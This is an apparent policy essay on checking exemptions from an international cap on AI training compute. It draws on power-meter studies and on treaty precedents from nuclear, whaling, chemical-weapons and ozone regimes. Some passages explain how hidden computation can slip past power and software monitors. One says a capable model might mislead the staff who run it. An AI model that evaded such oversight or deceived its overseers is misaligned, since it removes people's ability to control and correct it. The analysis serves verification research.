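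The software's weak point is the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left some of the declared work out of them, the software sometimes raised an alarm almost continuously, which an inspector would notice. In other cases it missed all 188 episodes without raising any alarm. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't prove compliance, and Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the software with work it should flag.

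The declared work in an exempt run would itself be training, and Kimpson did not test training as a declaration. In one of the study's checks, however, the software no longer flagged other runs that trained the whole model when training made up 7 per cent of the recordings. This suggests that a monitor that has learned to accept the institute's DNA training might also accept the training of a chatbot on the same chips.

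### Using energy to limit hidden work

Since an exempt run gives an operator good cover, an inspector may do better to ask how much extra work the chips could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked this out from measurements on a real A100, an older Nvidia chip. The total energy is

energy = (declared operations × energy for each) + (hidden operations × energy for each) + overhead.

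The inspector knows the total energy and the number of declared operations, but not the energy used per operation or the overhead, which includes cooling and idle power. In the measurements, an operation in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers it processed. A high energy total might therefore mean hidden work, or just declared work that used more energy than usual.

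The chips' time is also limited, so hidden operations have to fit into whatever capacity the declared run leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues used both limits to calculate the most hidden work that a meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the chip's full-speed capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip handles some other formats faster. This is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers also found that an operator could actually hide at least 0.41 times the chip's full-speed capacity in the declared format.

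The worst case arises when the declared work uses 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, close to the 40 per cent assumed for the DNA run. At full speed, the institute's 1,000 chips could do about 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 87 days. If the A100 results applied to them, the inspector would get these figures:

| What the inspector has | Hidden work, as a share of capacity | Hidden operations during the DNA run |
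|---|---|---|
| Power meter only, highest possible | 1.16 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Power meter only, shown to be achievable | At least 0.41 | At least 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Power meter, re-running and the tightest other restrictions | At most 0.059 | 4.4 × 10²³ |

If the inspector has only a meter, the institute might be able to hide a second run as large as the first. Re-running the declared work under the same conditions greatly reduces how much could be hidden, because the inspector can measure how much energy the work really takes. The 4.4 × 10²³ operations that could still be hidden are more than four times what Scher and colleagues would allow for further training of an existing model.

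This calculation assumes that the declared work was done, which a meter cannot show. An inspector could check this by re-running the work, but that cannot rule out extra work. The inspector would therefore need to use both methods, preferably on a cluster where the exempt run takes up nearly all the capacity or the operator has removed the spare chips.

None of these methods works at a site that inspectors do not know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes secret data centres as the hardest challenge in verifying limits on research. A developer could use an exempt run to learn how to train a model and then apply the lessons elsewhere, even if the declared site passed every check.

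### Telling one training purpose from another

None of these four power studies distinguishes training for one purpose from training for another. Gargiulo and Kulp's software has only three categories, so even if it classified correctly, it would label both a cancer model and a chatbot "training". It was not tested on scientific models. Kimpson's November alarm indicates only that the chip is doing something unlike the declaration, and Kimpson's software gave hidden training and non-AI work similar scores.

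Better meters might reveal more. Kimpson and colleagues mention earlier research that recovered a model's design from a chip's magnetic field when nobody was trying to hide it. This might help an inspector recognise Evo 2, which has an unusual design. But developers use the same design, the transformer, for both protein models and chatbots. A protein model and a chatbot could be the same size and differ only in their data, in which case the chips would do the same sequence of multiplications on different numbers.

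Evidence about purpose therefore has to come mainly from the code, the data and the saved copies, and re-running has to show that this evidence matches what the chips did. Together they can show fairly well that the institute trained a DNA model, but not that it wants the model for medicine, since somebody designing a pathogen might start with the same data.

### The conflict between assurance and secrecy

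The code and data that reveal most about a training run are also what a developer most wants to keep secret, because they are among an AI company's most valuable property. A medical run may also use patient records that belong to neither the developer nor the inspectors. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore requires supervised access, logs and protection against copying.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring may not solve the problem. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs. To check the size of a run, an inspector might ask about the number of chips, their connections and network traffic. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

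Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict what inspectors see, so the other side remains unsure whether that government is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI makes the loop worse because it can extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a government handed it over.

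He compares this with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

The loop threatens exemptions less than it threatens a general agreement. A government can decide not to apply for an exemption, and an applicant who refuses access can be turned down. The institute could also use a separate cluster with no commercial or military work on it, so inspectors would see little besides the declared run. An AI company that wanted an exemption for its newest general-purpose model would have much more to hide, and inspectors would have more reason to insist on access.

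#### Proposed remedies

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A system would give inspectors only an answer about compliance, and the inspected side could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. He also wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions become fixed, as seismologists did for two decades before the 1996 test ban. AI changes too fast for two decades of testing, so he suggests short rounds that could start unofficially.

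A more technical remedy from cryptography is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove that a developer used only permitted data for further training and skipped no updates. A hospital could in principle prove to a foreign inspector that it had trained a model only on approved patient records, without showing the inspector those records.

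According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), these proofs hide the data and the model but not the training method, which is often a trade secret too. They also take a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow to be practical and cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. The institute's model would have 5,000 times as many. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model the natural place to start, but a run that needs an exemption from a cap would typically be huge and train every parameter from scratch.

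For the next few years, an inspector who wants good evidence about an exempt run will probably have to see the code and at least some of the data. A developer who cannot accept that could train a smaller model below the cap.

### After the run

Suppose the inspectors correctly establish that the institute trained a 50-billion-parameter DNA model and nothing else. At two bytes per parameter, the model is a 100-gigabyte file that fits on a cheap portable drive, so knowing how the institute made it doesn't tell the inspectors who will have a copy next year.

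Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new AI model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. AI companies already watch for customers who try to make biological weapons, for example, but it is unclear how much they miss. No company monitors somebody who runs a copy of a model on private chips.

Retraining is just as hard to detect. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside its inspections, and lets anyone train with up to 10²² FLOP without reporting it. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in about a week. That is only a three-hundredth of the computation in the DNA run, but retraining usually takes far less computation than training from scratch. The institute, or anyone else with a copy of the model, could retrain it on viral genomes without breaking the draft's training limits, unless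 the exemption itself forbade this.

Inspectors could catch some of this later. Baker and colleagues suggest a rule that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. A retrained copy would not match the original's history, so inspectors at a large data centre would have grounds to question it. But two H100s have enough memory to hold the DNA model, so a small group using it to design a virus would not need a large data centre.

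## Deciding who may grant and use an exemption

Inspectors can do little about a model once copies have spread, so it matters who may train it and who keeps it afterwards. Each government or company could decide for itself whether its project qualifies for an exemption. An international body could instead license projects or do all the exempt work itself.

Under the PNE Treaty, each government decided for itself which of its explosions to label peaceful. This was acceptable to the United States and the Soviet Union because peaceful explosions and weapons tests had the same yield limit, so there was little to gain from mislabelling one. An exempt training run, however, would exceed the limit that everyone else has to obey. If governments could exempt their own runs, the cap would limit only the governments that chose to follow it.

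### Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set out a more international arrangement. States without nuclear weapons were to give up all nuclear explosive devices, and in return Article V promised them a share of the benefits of peaceful explosions. According to the text in the IAEA's *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995), they were to receive these benefits without discrimination, and the price of a device had to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. A state could obtain the benefits through an international body or directly from a nuclear-weapon state.

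The treaty also forbade the nuclear-weapon states from handing over a device or control of one. If another government had ordered an explosion to dig a harbour, for example, the supplier's own staff would have had to bring the device, fire it and keep its design secret.

#### Who would approve a project

In 1969, forty governments told the United Nations what kind of service they wanted for peaceful nuclear explosions. Most thought the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy, should run it. But their replies, in the United Nations' *Establishment, within the Framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, show little agreement on how much the Agency should decide.

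Canada wanted the international body to pass on requests and observe explosions, but not to choose between projects. The customer would pick a supplier, and the supplier would decide whether to help. Mexico wanted an independent service that would approve projects, with the nuclear-weapon states setting aside enough explosives each year to carry them all out. Iran proposed a compulsory study of each project's economics, partly to catch uneconomic explosions that might have some other purpose.

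With a future complete ban on weapon tests in mind, Sweden went furthest, proposing that an international body license every nuclear explosion, including those that the nuclear-weapon states carried out at home. It thought that final approval should come from a more central United Nations body, or from one that represented the members of the treaties concerned, rather than from the IAEA, because approving an explosion might amount to excusing a state from a treaty obligation. The same argument counts against letting an AI agreement's technical staff grant exemptions on their own.

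Some governments already had commercial concerns. Turkey asked the IAEA to prevent the nuclear powers from using a monopoly to make extra profits. Britain, which had engineers who could exploit the craters and cavities, asked the IAEA not to infringe commercial interests. The United States promised attractive terms, but only once the explosions were "technically and economically feasible", which left the supplier to decide when that was.

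#### Preparations for a service that nobody used

The IAEA nevertheless prepared to observe explosions, and in June 1972 its Board of Governors approved rules for doing so, which the IAEA's *Guidelines for the International Observation by the Agency of Nuclear Explosions* (1973) sets out. Observers would watch the device around the clock from the time it left the supplier's territory until it exploded, but they would see only the outside of its canister. Their main job was to keep the host country from learning anything about the design, though they would also check that the explosion served its declared purpose. If they reported a problem that nobody corrected, the Agency could, with the Board's approval, ask for the device to be removed from the country.

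By the end of 1974 the Agency also had a procedure for handling requests and a register of states willing to supply explosions or advice. An advisory group first met in September 1975, with representatives of 39 states. It drew up principles for the agreements that Article V required and four possible legal forms for them. The group last met in August 1977.

Very few countries asked the IAEA for help with peaceful nuclear explosions. Delcoigne's *A Review of IAEA Activities Relating to PNE* records that Romania asked for information about oil wells and Czechoslovakia about gas. In 1971 Madagascar asked whether an explosion could remove a rock obstructing a harbour project. Four nuclear-weapon states offered to send experts, but Madagascar did not pursue the matter. In 1976 the IAEA sent a mission to Egypt's Qattara Depression, a desert basin below sea level, but no request for an explosion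 followed. The Agency's 1995 account mentions only the Egyptian mission and says the Agency received no other requests for services or information. It evidently overlooked the three requests that Delcoigne, a member of the Agency's own explosions unit, had listed 20 years earlier.

Lack of customers explains the failure better than quarrels over procedure do. The Agency had observation rules and willing suppliers before it had a defined project. Governments had little reason to plan one after Plowshare's disappointing results, and fallout from blasting a canal or harbour might have violated the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In 1985 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty noted that nobody had yet demonstrated the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

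The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty finally set aside the promise in Article V without amending it. At their 2000 review conference, they agreed to interpret the article in light of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, according to the excerpts in the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2000). That treaty bans every nuclear explosion, so there are no longer any benefits to distribute under Article V. States without nuclear weapons gave up little in practice. They would give up much more in a similar retreat on AI if exempt models were already producing useful medicines.

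### Two voting rules for the same AI exemption

The most detailed exemption clause for a training cap appears in two versions, one in the 2025 draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website and one in the later draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Both allow exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agreement's director-general considers safe. An exemption can permit supervised training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it can create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

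The list is broader than it looks. Most safety evaluations test an existing model, so exceeding the cap for a safety evaluation might mean training a dangerous model in order to study it. "Medical technology" could cover a DNA model or a chatbot for doctors. Only the director-general's judgement limits the last category, and neither clause gives a standard for "safe".

The two versions differ mainly in who has to agree.

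| | Book treaty | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants an exemption | The treaty's agency, after a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council | The technical body |
| Who can block it | More than a third of the council | Any one council member |
| What happens if the council does nothing | No exemption | The exemption stands |

An applicant under the book treaty has to win votes. On a council of 15, for instance, ten members could approve a run over the objections of the United States and China. Smaller states would have some bargaining power, and might ask for access to the finished model in return for their support. But a majority could let one great power exceed the cap over the objection of its rival, which might then leave the treaty.

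The later draft avoids that danger by starting with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without both countries, and that a small council can respond faster. Routine exemptions would be easier to get, since the technical body could grant them without waiting for a vote. But the director-general would have good reason to anticipate what both governments would accept, because they jointly appoint the director-general and can jointly end the appointment.

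Other countries would have no vote. The council could invite some of them to join its discussions, but a French hospital that wanted to exceed the cap would still depend on Washington and Beijing. The two governments might also trade favours, since nothing in the clause prevents them from accepting each other's exemptions and blocking everyone else's.

### One laboratory above the cap

The third arrangement replaces licences with a single exempt developer. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can.

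The consortium's researchers would first try to match existing models with designs that they could prove safe, rather than build the largest model they could. If they succeeded, they would slowly increase the models' abilities. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop until somebody made a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be narrow scientific tools, such as successors to AlphaFold. General-purpose systems would come later, and member states would share the benefits.

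The laboratory would have no internet connection, its staff would undergo background checks, and leaking secrets would carry a prison sentence. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. They concede that central control could slow safety research, which benefits from competing approaches, and propose a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They do not address whether governments would agree to any of this.

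In *Taking control*, the consortium would also enforce the cap and regulate other developers' larger permitted runs, or certify somebody else to do it. Sweden's 1969 objection applies even more strongly here, because the same organisation would do the exempt work, police everyone else and help decide whether its own models were safe.

Later proposals are more cautious. A treaty that Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil in 2023 would set up an agency to study powerful AI but would not exempt the agency from its ban. The agency could lift the cap if it found compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project only as one possible condition for ending their restrictions, along with years of demonstrated success in making AI systems act as people intend.

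#### Too dangerous for one, too dangerous for all

The obvious objection to an exempt laboratory is that the people who run it would not know how to build powerful AI safely either. The cap exists because of that ignorance, and an international charter does not remove it. Critics also argue that the laboratory should not do runs just above the cap unless they are clearly safe, in which case governments will ask why their own hospitals cannot do them.

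Supporters can reply that the laboratory would be more secure than a company, that many governments would control it together, and that countries will demand benefits only larger models can provide. The strength of these replies depends on how dangerous those models would be.

Tight security is a good answer if the danger is misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a biological weapon cannot use a model that never leaves a guarded building. The laboratory could still share the benefits by releasing a drug that the model designed, without releasing the model. But Hausenloy and colleagues choose a poor example when they cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. An AI laboratory would have to keep its secrets from rival states, and although the Manhattan Project hid the work of 130,000 people from the public, it had Soviet spies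 inside it.

Shared control is the best response if the danger is rivalry. A company or government that fears losing a race has reason to cut corners on safety, and a joint project removes much of that fear. But it also concentrates valuable research in one project that members might try to exploit for themselves. The host country might seize the laboratory in a crisis, or one member's scientists might take what they had learned back to a national programme. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore let all members share the benefits but only some join the most advanced research. The excluded members would then wonder what the others were learning.

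Neither reply works well if the danger is loss of control, meaning that the model acts against the people running it. Guards and background checks are designed to stop people. Cutting the model off from the internet helps more, but staff must still read and act on its output, and a sufficiently capable model might mislead them. A vote by 50 governments would not make the model safer. Demand for the benefits does not answer this danger at all, because wanting a medicine does not reduce the risk of making it.

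Being the only developer does help in one way, because a laboratory without competitors can stop when its tests look bad, whereas a company in a race may feel that it can't. But that protection comes from the rule about stopping, and it lasts only as long as the member governments resist pressure for results. So the objection holds for any training run whose safety nobody can establish beforehand, but not for the consortium's early work on narrow scientific tools.

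This problem did not arise under Article V, because a nuclear device has no aims of its own. It therefore made sense to leave the devices with the states that already had them and let those states carry out peaceful explosions for others.

### Who would get the benefits

The Article V principle of sharing the service but keeping the device suits AI better than it ever suited explosions. Suppose the research institute from the inspection example has finished its DNA model with 50 billion parameters. A hospital in Madagascar could send it a stretch of 100,000 DNA letters, longer than most human genes. Reading it would take

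2 × 50 billion × 100,000 = 10¹⁶ FLOP.

At the earlier estimate of $1 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation would cost about one cent, compared with $3 million for the training run. If the institute were barred from charging for research and development, as Article V barred the nuclear suppliers, almost any hospital could afford the service.

The institute could still refuse to serve a country, favour its partners or study the genetic data customers sent. The exemption clauses in the two drafts do not require an exempt developer to serve anyone. An agreement would have to add that requirement, and perhaps let an outside body hear complaints. Otherwise, countries without large AI developers would be accepting the cap in exchange for a promise much weaker than Article V.

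A company with an exemption would have a further advantage, because the cap would stop its competitors from catching up. A stricter cap would make an exemption more valuable, so companies would lobby harder for one. A price limit like the one in Article V would reduce the profit, though it might also discourage companies from paying for useful runs. A public laboratory would not need to make a profit, but its member governments would have to fund it.

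Applying for an exemption could also expose a company's secrets. In the book treaty, the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. In the later draft, the technical body shares this information with the United States and China so that they can check compliance themselves. A European company would have to accept that the governments of its two largest foreign competitors knew about its training run.

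### Withdrawing permission after the run

The IAEA could have asked a supplier to take back an unexploded device, but an AI regulator who acts after a training run has to deal with a finished model, and perhaps with patients and companies that depend on it.

*Taking control* proposes a "kill switch" that would let regulators halt a run or withdraw access to a model already in use. They would hold regular drills to measure how long this took. The plan is sensible for a model that customers reach through the developer's own computers, but it would not affect downloaded or stolen copies. A single guarded laboratory has the advantage here because it could lock the model away without tracing copies at dozens of licensed companies.

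Under the later draft, each member of the council can veto any decision by the technical body. The United States or China could therefore block an exemption at the start, and presumably could also block a decision to cancel one. If an American company held the exempt model, the United States could keep the exemption in force even after new tests had shown that the model was dangerous. China could do the same for a Chinese company.

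An expiry date would solve part of this problem. If every exemption ended after a year, the developer would need a new one to go on using the model, and either government could veto it. The developer would also have a reason to keep the model where inspectors could see it, since a missing copy would be good grounds for refusal.

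## Recognising a loophole: whaling, chemical weapons and ozone treaties

No observer ever attended a peaceful explosion under the PNE Treaty, and no regulator has yet exempted a training run from a cap. Three other treaties have exemptions that governments have used for decades: the whaling convention of 1946, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The whaling convention is the clearest case of a treaty whose exemption became a loophole.

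### Scientific whaling

Article VIII of the whaling convention allows any member government to permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government decides how many and on what conditions. The rest of the convention does not apply to those whales, and the whalers may sell the meat. The government must report its permits to the International Whaling Commission, whose Scientific Committee reviews and comments on proposed permits but cannot refuse one.

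Governments made little use of research permits while commercial whaling was legal. Japan killed 840 whales under them in the 31 years before the ban, about 27 a year, according to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. In 1982 the Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in the 1985/86 Antarctic season. Japan filed an objection, which freed it from the ban, but withdrew the objection in 1986. Its first Antarctic research permits covered the 1987/88 season, the one after its last commercial season there.

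The International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches* records about 17,600 whales killed by Japan under permit between 1987 and 2019, or roughly 550 a year, 20 times the earlier rate. Iceland, Norway and South Korea together killed about 900 under their own permits.

Part of such a jump could have an innocent explanation. Before the moratorium, biologists could sample whales that commercial fleets had killed anyway, but afterwards they needed a permit for each whale. A training cap would similarly cause a rush of applications from researchers who had never needed permission before, so a regulator should not treat the rush itself as evidence of abuse.

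Iceland's permits are harder to excuse. It had not objected to the moratorium and was bound by it, but it killed about 90 whales a year under permits from 1986 to 1989. The Commission had resolved in 1986 that the products of such hunts should mainly serve local consumption. Iceland nevertheless exported most of them to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). Norway had kept its objection, so it could hunt commercially without claiming a scientific purpose. It killed fewer than 300 whales under permits and stopped issuing them in 1994, a year after it resumed commercial whaling.

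#### How the court judged Japan's programme

Australia sued Japan in 2010 over its second Antarctic whaling programme, JARPA II. The judges had to decide whether the programme was really for science, and exempting AI training runs by purpose raises the same difficulty. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the Court rejected Australia's four criteria for scientific research and offered none of its own. It instead asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

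Under this test, neither the government's opinion of its programme nor its officials' private motives settled the matter. Selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the programme, but Japan could not kill more whales than the research justified in order to fund the research.

JARPA II failed mainly because of its planned and actual catches. It planned to kill about 850 minke whales a season, roughly twice as many as the first programme, JARPA, although the two had much the same aims. It also planned to kill 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, which by Japan's own calculations were too few to answer the research questions. In seven seasons the whalers killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and they fell far short of the minke target in all but one season. Yet Japan never revised its targets or objectives, and said it could still get meaningful results from the smaller catch.

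| Antarctic seasons | Planned catch per season | Average killed per season |
|---|---|---|
| 1987/88 to 1994/95 (JARPA) | 300 for most seasons | 306 |
| 1995/96 to 2004/05 (JARPA) | 400 | 437 |
| 2005/06 to 2013/14 (JARPA II) | 950 | 435 |
| 2014/15 | None | 0 |
| 2015/16 to 2018/19 (new programme) | 333 | 334 |

The plans for minke whales in JARPA from 1995 and in JARPA II allowed catches 10 per cent above or below target. The averages include whales that crews killed but lost.

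The Court also found that JARPA II had no end date and involved little cooperation with other researchers. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the programme's objectives. By twelve votes to four, the judges ruled that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

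They also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans for review. A government can therefore follow the review procedure for an exemption and still abuse the exemption.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* objects that the majority called the work scientific research but denied that it was for purposes of scientific research. It also argues that reviewing a research plan was the Scientific Committee's job. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because a real experiment can use far more whales than it needs, and the extra ones then serve some other purpose. The second is stronger, since judges are not biologists. But the committee could only comment, so if the Court had left the review to it, nobody could have stopped the programme.

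#### What Japan did next

Japan obeyed the order and caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. But the order covered only JARPA II, and Japan continued whaling in the North Pacific under separate permits.

In October 2015 Japan changed the terms on which it accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, excluding disputes about living resources of the sea. It then began a new Antarctic programme with a smaller catch and a twelve-year limit, which addressed two of the Court's criticisms. But an expert panel convened by the International Whaling Commission had already found that the plan did not show a need to kill whales. Applicants can also learn from a published test what to write in their next application.

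In 2019 Japan left the Commission, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Its catch fell from about 640 whales under its 2018 permits, counting the Antarctic season that ended in 2019, to 307 in 2020, its first full year of commercial whaling.

The moratorium has lasted longer than the loophole. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that a proposal to open a path back to commercial whaling failed at the Commission's meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, in October 2026.

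Australia's lawsuit worked, but it took nearly four years, and Japan's whalers killed almost 800 more whales in the Antarctic between the application and the judgment. If a court took as long to rule on an exempt training run of 87 days, the model would be finished long before the ruling.

### Small amounts of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons completely, but doctors and defence laboratories have legitimate uses for some of the same substances. Schedule 1 of the treaty lists the most dangerous ones, including the nerve agent sarin and a nitrogen mustard that doctors have used against cancer. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows governments to make and use Schedule 1 substances only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work includes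 testing gas masks and antidotes.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that holds Schedule 1 chemicals for a permitted purpose must also strictly limit the types and amounts to what that purpose can justify. It may not hold more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. A government that deceives inspectors about its purpose still cannot legally build up a large stock.

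The limits on production equipment have the same purpose. With a few exceptions, each country may make these chemicals at only one small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and the equipment may not be set up to run continuously.

| Where production takes place | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility | All four | Within the national tonne |
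| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each |

Each government approves its own facilities without an international vote, but it must describe a new one to the inspectors at least 180 days before work starts. Every year the government also reports what the facility made and used, and what it expects to make next year. Laboratories in the last row of the table are exempt from declarations and inspections, but this exemption doesn't cover protective work, the purpose closest to weapons.

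A government can send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which may not pass them on. Both sides normally notify the inspectors at least 30 days ahead. A later change waived the 30-day wait for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. The parties could therefore relax the rule for a harmless use while keeping it for everything else.

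The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the inspections. At the end of 2024, 24 countries had a total of 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors visited 11 of them that year, or 39 per cent, compared with 3 per cent of ordinary chemical plants. Schedule 1 inspections took about 21 inspector-days on average. There is no sign of rapid growth since, as 24 countries also declared planned activities for 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

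The amounts seem small too. Eight countries declared chemical weapons when they joined, and inspectors verified the elimination of about 70,500 tonnes of the most serious category. Governments kept 2.9 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals from those stocks for permitted purposes, about one part in 24,000. That figure excludes anything they made afterwards.

For 2023, countries declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, and both sender and recipient reported all but one of them. For less dangerous chemicals, the two sides' records disagreed on 567 of 807 larger transfers. Most of those mismatches are probably clerical, but they would make a real diversion much harder to notice.

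Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in any of their 200 industry inspections in 2024, although 11 raised issues that needed further attention. But this record doesn't cover what a state fails to declare. After Syria joined the treaty in 2013, inspectors spent more than ten years trying to establish the full extent of its weapons programme, and its declaration was still unresolved at the end of 2024. Syria's government had no need to misuse the medical exemption when it could leave parts of the programme out of its declaration. A training cap would have the same gap if data centres went undeclared.

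### Exemptions from the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol bans the production of many chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but its members can still allow production for "essential uses" under rules they adopted in 1992. A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and there is no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Existing stocks must also be too small to meet the need.

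The best-known essential use was in asthma inhalers, which used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to spray the medicine. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs for most purposes by 1996, when many patients still had no good substitute. Manufacturers then developed inhalers with other propellants or dry powder, and by the mid-2010s governments had stopped asking for the exemption.

Farmers had their own exemption for methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored food. Under rules from 1997, a use is "critical" if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and no feasible alternative suits the crop and local conditions. A government also has to show that somebody is working on alternatives. It requests a stated number of tonnes, a committee of technical experts examines the request, and the treaty's members decide together, usually for one year at a time.

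Collective approval did not keep the exemption small at first. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, except for exempt uses. The members approved exemptions for about 16,000 tonnes that year, nearly 60 per cent of it for the United States. American farmers could use 37 per cent of the country's 1991 level, more than the general limit of 30 per cent just before the ban. Part of the difference had to come from stocks. The American demands caused such a dispute that the members held an extraordinary meeting in 2004 to settle them.

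| Year | Approved for critical uses in the United States | Share of 1991 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,550 tonnes | 37% |
| 2008 | 5,360 tonnes | 21% |
| 2011 | 2,060 tonnes | 8% |
| 2014 | 440 tonnes | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 tonnes | 1% |
| 2017 | None | 0% |

By the early 2020s the worldwide total had fallen to a few tens of tonnes. Farmers could replace the gas in most uses once they had tested other chemicals and methods, and governments could ask at each yearly review whether they had.

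The treaty also has a quite different exemption for methyl bromide, which lets governments use as much as they like to treat traded goods against pests (quarantine and pre-shipment use). Governments decide for themselves what qualifies and report the amounts. This use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year.

This is better evidence about self-granted permits than a comparison of different treaties, because the chemical and the governments are the same. The comparison is still imperfect, since quarantine is probably harder to do without the gas, which importing countries often require. But the European Union ended even this use in 2010, so at least some of the remaining use elsewhere is probably due to habit and cost.

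### Warning signs, and which of them an AI inspector could see

Japan's whaling had five features that might have warned an observer before any court ruled. An AI inspector could check for most of them.

| Warning sign | In Japan's programme | Evidence in an exempt training run |
|---|---|---|
| The user grants its own permit | Article VIII let Japan decide | The text of the agreement |
| The quantity does not fit the purpose | Targets doubled for similar aims | Requested FLOP, and tests of copies saved during the run |
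| The user sells the product | Whale meat | Contracts and customer records, but not use on private computers |
| The results are weak | Two papers in over seven years | Publications and tests, mostly after the run |
| There is no end date | JARPA II was open-ended | The permit |

Quantity is the most useful sign of a loophole, and AI inspectors could measure it better than the judges could. Suppose the research institute in the earlier example trains its DNA model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the lowest proposed cap. Inspectors could ask for the copy saved at 10²⁴ FLOP, where the cap would have stopped the run, and test how well it and the finished model classify genetic variants. If the two did equally well, the last two-thirds of the run added nothing to the stated purpose.

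An institute limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would have planned its run differently, probably with a smaller model, and might have done better than the saved copy. The comparison would therefore tend to overstate the benefit of the exemption, which makes a poor result stronger evidence against it. A poor result would not prove bad faith, because developers can't predict exactly how much a larger run will help. A second application of the same size after such a result would be more suspicious, as Japan's unchanged targets were.

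Sales alone are a poor sign of a loophole. Inhaler makers and strawberry growers sold their products, and those sales were the reason for their exemptions. A hospital that pays for an exempt diagnostic model is using it as intended. The inspector should worry if most of the income comes from something the permit doesn't mention, such as a chatbot.

Weak results are also ambiguous, since honest research often fails. They matter most when the developer asks for another run without changing its plan.

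Chemical weapons research shows that a permit can have some of these features without being abused. Each government approves its own Schedule 1 facilities, and the exemption never expires. A hard limit on quantity and frequent inspections probably make up for this. It also helps that sarin has almost no lawful buyers, whereas whale meat had a market. A large general-purpose model would have a far bigger market than either, so self-granted permits would be riskier for AI than for chemical research.

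### What three treaties cannot prove

Three well-known treaties cannot show how often exemptions become loopholes. The whaling exemption is famous because it went wrong, and dozens of other treaties may have exemptions that cause so little trouble that nobody writes about them. Abuse of the chemical weapons exemption could also have gone undetected. And the treaties differ in so many ways that no one can say how much of the decline in methyl bromide came from yearly votes and how much from better alternatives.

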